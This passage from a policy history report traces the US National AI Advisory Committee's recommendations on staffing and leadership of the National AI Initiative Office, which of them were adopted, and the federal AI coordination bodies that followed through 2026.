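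The committee concluded that the Initiative Office could not meet its legal duties without more staff and a leader. The director's post had been vacant since August 2022, and for most of its existence the office had had three full-time-equivalent detailees (federal employees on loan from other agencies) and nine advisers in total. Parker had run the office for about 19 of the 27 months covered, so these staffing figures apply mainly to her time there. The small staff also helps to explain why NIST supported the committee. NIST had set aside half as many staff for that task alone as the office had detailees to help coordinate the whole government.

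Other federal AI work was short of money too. The Act had authorized more than $1 billion in fiscal year 2021 for AI work at NIST, the NSF, the Energy Department and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. But authorization only permits spending, and Congress did not appropriate the full amount.

The committee wanted the President and OSTP to appoint a director immediately, and to fill the post of US chief technology officer, which had been empty throughout Biden's term. It also asked for at least six full-time-equivalent permanent employees in the Initiative Office who knew both AI governance and how the executive branch works. Detailees go back to their own agencies, so permanent staff would have kept contacts and experience in the office. Neither the appointments nor the extra staff would have given the office any power over agencies.

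The committee proposed that the President create a Chief Responsible AI Officer by executive order and define the officer's authority to coordinate with agencies. The officer would put principles of trustworthy AI into practice across the government, develop a single interagency strategy, and decide which other agencies needed chief AI officers. The committee left open whether the officer would sit in the White House budget office or the Initiative Office, though an officer in the budget office would have had far more leverage.

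The committee's most ambitious proposal was an Emerging Technology Council, which the Vice President might chair. Its members would include the national security adviser, the directors of OSTP and the budget office, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of ten departments. The council would give equal weight to civil rights, the economy and national security, and handle issues that fell between existing White House councils. This would have moved coordination from research officials to the Cabinet. The committee suggested that the council could either fill in until OSTP and the Initiative Office were stronger or work alongside them for longer.

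The committee conceded that OSTP and other White House offices already "successfully coordinate AI". But it complained that each office covered its own field, with overlaps and gaps between them, and that none had the resources to coordinate technology policy across all of them. This distinction is reasonable, but the proposals do not form a single plan. The committee presented them as alternatives because the right choice depended on relationships inside the White House. If Biden had adopted them all, a director, a chief technology officer, a Chief Responsible AI Officer and a new council would have had overlapping jobs.

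The committee wanted agencies to put a senior official in charge of AI, with enough staff and authority to decide whether a system was appropriate to adopt at all. Trump's December 2020 order had let agencies give this job to junior staff. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, a Stanford study by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, examined how far the government had carried out two executive orders on AI and the AI in Government Act. The committee concluded from it that agencies need senior leaders and strategic plans to meet such requirements on time.

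The study is not independent support for the committee's view, because Ho was a member of the committee and the committee thanked Lawrence and Cui among the people who had made its report possible. This does not make the study wrong, since outsiders can check much of what agencies have published. The committee's call for more money for NIST raises a similar problem, because NIST administered the committee and had an interest in the recommendation. The recommendation was probably sound, since NIST did have new duties and incomplete funding.

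At the April meeting, Raimondo told members that proper regulation takes time and that the government needed ways to "do no harm" within weeks or months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *President’s AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership*. New posts and councils were unlikely to help that quickly.

### The four members who wanted more

Four members submitted a separate statement, *Member Perspective* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), and published it the day before the meeting. They were Janet Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society; Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the company Vera; Frank Pasquale, a law professor; and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO.

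They welcomed many of the recommendations but argued that the problems of AI governance were not only "immediate and tactical". They had wanted the committee to base all of its work on a framework of rights, like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that OSTP published in October 2022. The final text only mentioned the Blueprint, and they considered that mention insufficient. They also wanted Congress to legislate, beginning with data privacy, and to develop audits and impact assessments that would give people redress when AI harmed them.

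The statement exposes a limit of the majority's approach, which gave more detail on who should lead than on what should take priority when rights and commercial interests conflict. A well-staffed office can coordinate a bad policy as efficiently as a good one. But the four members mainly demanded legislation, which neither the President nor the Initiative Office could provide.

Haven and colleagues also called for much more public debate, and here the committee did change. It held three public meetings in its first year and sessions almost every month in its second. In June 2023 it heard from civil rights groups, disability advocates and unions. It also set up a working group on "Rights-Respecting AI". The four members may have influenced these changes, but the committee attributed its new pace to how quickly AI and AI policy were moving.

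### Which recommendations took effect

OSTP rebuilt the leadership of the Initiative Office in stages. MeriTalk reported that Mark Latonero became its deputy director early in 2023, on detail from NIST, and that Deirdre Mulligan, a law professor at Berkeley, took over Parker's other post, deputy chief technology officer, and became the office's principal adviser. The directorship was still vacant at Parker's Senate hearing on 16 May, but OSTP (2023), a staff list for 2 October, names Wade Shen as director and Latonero as his deputy. Shen must therefore have taken the post between those dates, after a vacancy of nine to fourteen months. The committee and the senators had both pressed for an appointment, though no document shows that either prompted it.

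The committee published its own account of its influence a year after the first report, in NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024). It matched its recommendations to "corresponding" White House actions, almost all of them in Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The list leaves out the new director, although this was one of the committee's clearest requests. Its main requests on coordination fared as follows:

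| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Director of the Initiative Office | In post by October 2023 (OSTP) |
| US chief technology officer | Only deputies on the October 2023 staff list (OSTP) |
| Six permanent staff for the office | No sign of adoption; the committee asked for full staffing again in 2025 |
| Chief Responsible AI Officer | Not among the adoptions the committee listed (NAIAC) |
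| Emerging Technology Council | White House AI Council, limited to AI (NAIAC) |
| Senior AI official in each agency | Chief AI officers required by the October 2023 order (NAIAC) |

The chief AI officers are the closest match. From December 2023, the budget office and OSTP regularly brought them together in a council, according to MeriTalk's *Meet the Expanded Roster of Federal Agency CAIOs*. The federal chief information officer chaired it, and Austin Bonner, a deputy chief technology officer at OSTP, was vice chair. Parker had asked senators for almost the same arrangement in May 2023, but she wanted the Initiative Office to share the leadership. It is hard to credit either Parker or the committee, because they made their cases within three weeks of each other and the Defense Department and the health department already had such officers.

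Some of the other recommendations match the order only loosely. The committee matched its proposed Digital Service Academy, an accredited university to train technologists for the government, to an instruction to identify hiring priorities and speed up recruitment. It had also asked for a trial of NIST's risk framework in at least three agencies, with a report on the lessons after a year. The order went further in one way, by telling several agencies to adopt the framework, but the tally mentions no such report. The committee had more direct influence in Congress, where the sponsors of a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, cited its work as a foundation.

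The gains were also fragile because most depended on one executive order. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, although in April his budget office told agencies to keep their chief AI officers.

### Later reports and new members

NAIAC (2024) reported that the committee had held 26 public sessions and published 18 papers of recommendations by May 2024. Several of the papers concerned coordination. In October 2023 the committee proposed a rapid response team, drawn from several agencies, to monitor AI risks and work with industry and universities. The following month it recommended a trial system through which developers and users could report harm from AI systems already in use. In December it urged the government to put an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and it later recorded this as implemented. However, the paper's title, *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety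 Institute*, suggests that the plan already existed.

The committee also issued a statement on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Members warned that the idea should not distract from present harms or displace discussion of AI's benefits, though they did not reject it.

The committee paid less attention to its duty to assess the Initiative itself. None of the papers in NAIAC's second-year list covers progress against the strategic plan's metrics. The first report's passage on staffing and money, only a few pages long, was the closest the committee came to auditing Parker's old office.

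The law-enforcement subcommittee finally appeared at a public meeting in October 2023. Its ten members included a deputy to the Miami police chief, an executive of the data company Palantir, and a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union. NIST's archive includes a September 2024 paper on field testing AI tools for police.

Meanwhile, the full committee had shrunk from 27 members to 23. Those who had left by May 2024 included Pasquale and Yll Bajraktari, who had chaired the competitiveness group. In September 2024 Raimondo appointed four more members, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced. Aneesh Chopra, the first US chief technology officer, and Beth Cobert, a former deputy director of the budget office, brought direct experience of running technology and management across the government. The others were Christopher Howard of Arizona State University and Angie Cooper of the policy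 institute Heartland Forward.

### Advice to the second Trump administration

Before the election, the committee was preparing for a change of President. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) Hybrid Meeting, October 10, 2024* (2024) lists a draft transition report on the agenda for that day's meeting in San Diego. Members then scheduled a vote on their advice to Trump, to be held on 28 January 2025, eight days after his inauguration (NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2025)). FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* reported that they approved ten priorities.

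In its draft of 22 January, NAIAC (2025) again asked for a fully staffed Initiative Office, which suggests that the 2023 request for more staff was still unmet. The committee also suggested a chief technology officer as the senior White House official for AI. The director of the Initiative Office would report to this officer, who could also chair the Select Committee, the interagency committee under the Act. In its section on government, the committee no longer proposed a Chief Responsible AI Officer or an Emerging Technology Council. The new arrangement was simpler than the 2023 proposals and would have placed two of the Act's three bodies under one official.

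Members tried to make the advice attractive to Trump. They cited his first-term executive orders throughout and noted that his first administration had a chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios. They also wrote that Trump had signed the 2020 Act in December 2019, when in fact he had vetoed the bill that contained it. They probably confused it with the previous year's defense bill, which he signed on the date they gave. But they also recommended building on the Biden-era Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and giving the AI Safety Institute more money, which he was unlikely to welcome.

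By March the committee had voted on a final text, which was to go to NIST and the Commerce Secretary, then to the White House, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025). A source told the outlet that the text would be public within days or weeks. No final version seems to be public, and there is no known White House response.

### The committee's status in 2026

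The committee survived the Trump administration's closure of other federal advisory panels in 2025. Early that year, Trump ordered agencies to close panels that no law required, according to Saving Seafood's (2025) report on several marine and climate committees. In June the Commerce Department formally ended panels including three that advised the Census Bureau, according to The Census Project's *Trump Administration Officially Disbands Census Advisory Committees* (2025). Congress had required the AI committee by law, which probably protected it.

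The committee is easily confused with another panel that did close, a General Services Administration advisory committee that began studying the responsible use of AI in government shortly before the 2024 election. The Fulcrum reported that members of that panel, which had no role under the Act, received an email ending their work on 25 February 2025.

The committee can remain in existence under the Act without being active. NIST updated the committee's official page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, on 22 July 2026. The page lists no members or upcoming meetings and tells readers to email for the current membership. It still invites nominations and links to archived reports. It also says members may be asked to advise on America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's main AI policy document, so NIST has adapted the committee's role to the new administration.

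The committee may still have members. The four people appointed in September 2024 have terms that run until September 2027, unless they have resigned or the Secretary has removed them. The original members' three-year terms ended around April 2025, and they could continue only if the Secretary reappointed them. If the Secretary has made no further appointments, the committee has at most four members, fewer than the nine its charter requires.

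### Parker's return to OSTP

In December 2024 Trump chose Parker as executive director of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), another panel of outside experts, and as counselor to OSTP's director, according to Axios' *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024). Kratsios, under whom she had been deputy chief technology officer, was to lead OSTP. Trump had a separate adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, David Sacks. Parker started in January 2025, became OSTP's principal deputy director and left in August.

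Parker, the Initiative Office's founding director, had returned to a post near the top of the organization that houses it. There is no evidence that she ran the office again, and it is unclear who has directed it since Biden left office. The committee was finishing its transition report when she arrived, so she was well placed to see it or to arrange the meeting with officials that members had requested, but there is no record that she did either. The advisory panel she was now formally responsible for was PCAST.

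### Reauthorization and the 2026 task force

By this time, the Act's three bodies were among many involved in federal AI policy. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a September report by GAO, the congressional audit agency, counted 94 AI requirements for federal agencies in laws, executive orders and guidance.

The House Science Committee returned to the Act on 14 January 2026, with Kratsios as its witness. The hearing was mainly about the AI Action Plan but was also meant to inform legislation to reauthorize the Act, according to the hearing charter by the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). One question in the charter was how OSTP was coordinating agencies' work on the plan. The Initiative does not expire until 2031, so Congress did not have to act to keep the three bodies. Reauthorization would let legislators strengthen them, for example by funding permanent staff for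 the Initiative Office or requiring the White House to answer the advisory committee's reports, or abolish a body that the administration hardly uses.

OSTP had long been weak. A former staff member told Statecraft that the office "has no formal power" and controls no budget, and that the National Security Council usually has more influence on technology. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were competing to lead the administration's response to AI, and Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

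On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate the federal effort on AI, which he called the "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The task force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

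This arrangement resembles the Emerging Technology Council that the committee proposed in 2023, in that senior officials with direct access to the President coordinate policy. But it overlaps with much of the work that Congress assigned to the Act's bodies. Congress made the interagency committee responsible for coordinating agencies and the Initiative Office responsible for outreach to the public and industry. Clayton's position also departs sharply from the Act, which barred anyone acting under the Initiative from directing intelligence activities. The country's senior intelligence official now leads the coordination of AI policy, including civilian policy.

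The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to do its work. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of AI models. Congress told the AI advisory committee to advise the President on subjects including safety, security and legal accountability, but the task force assigned the report to PCAST.
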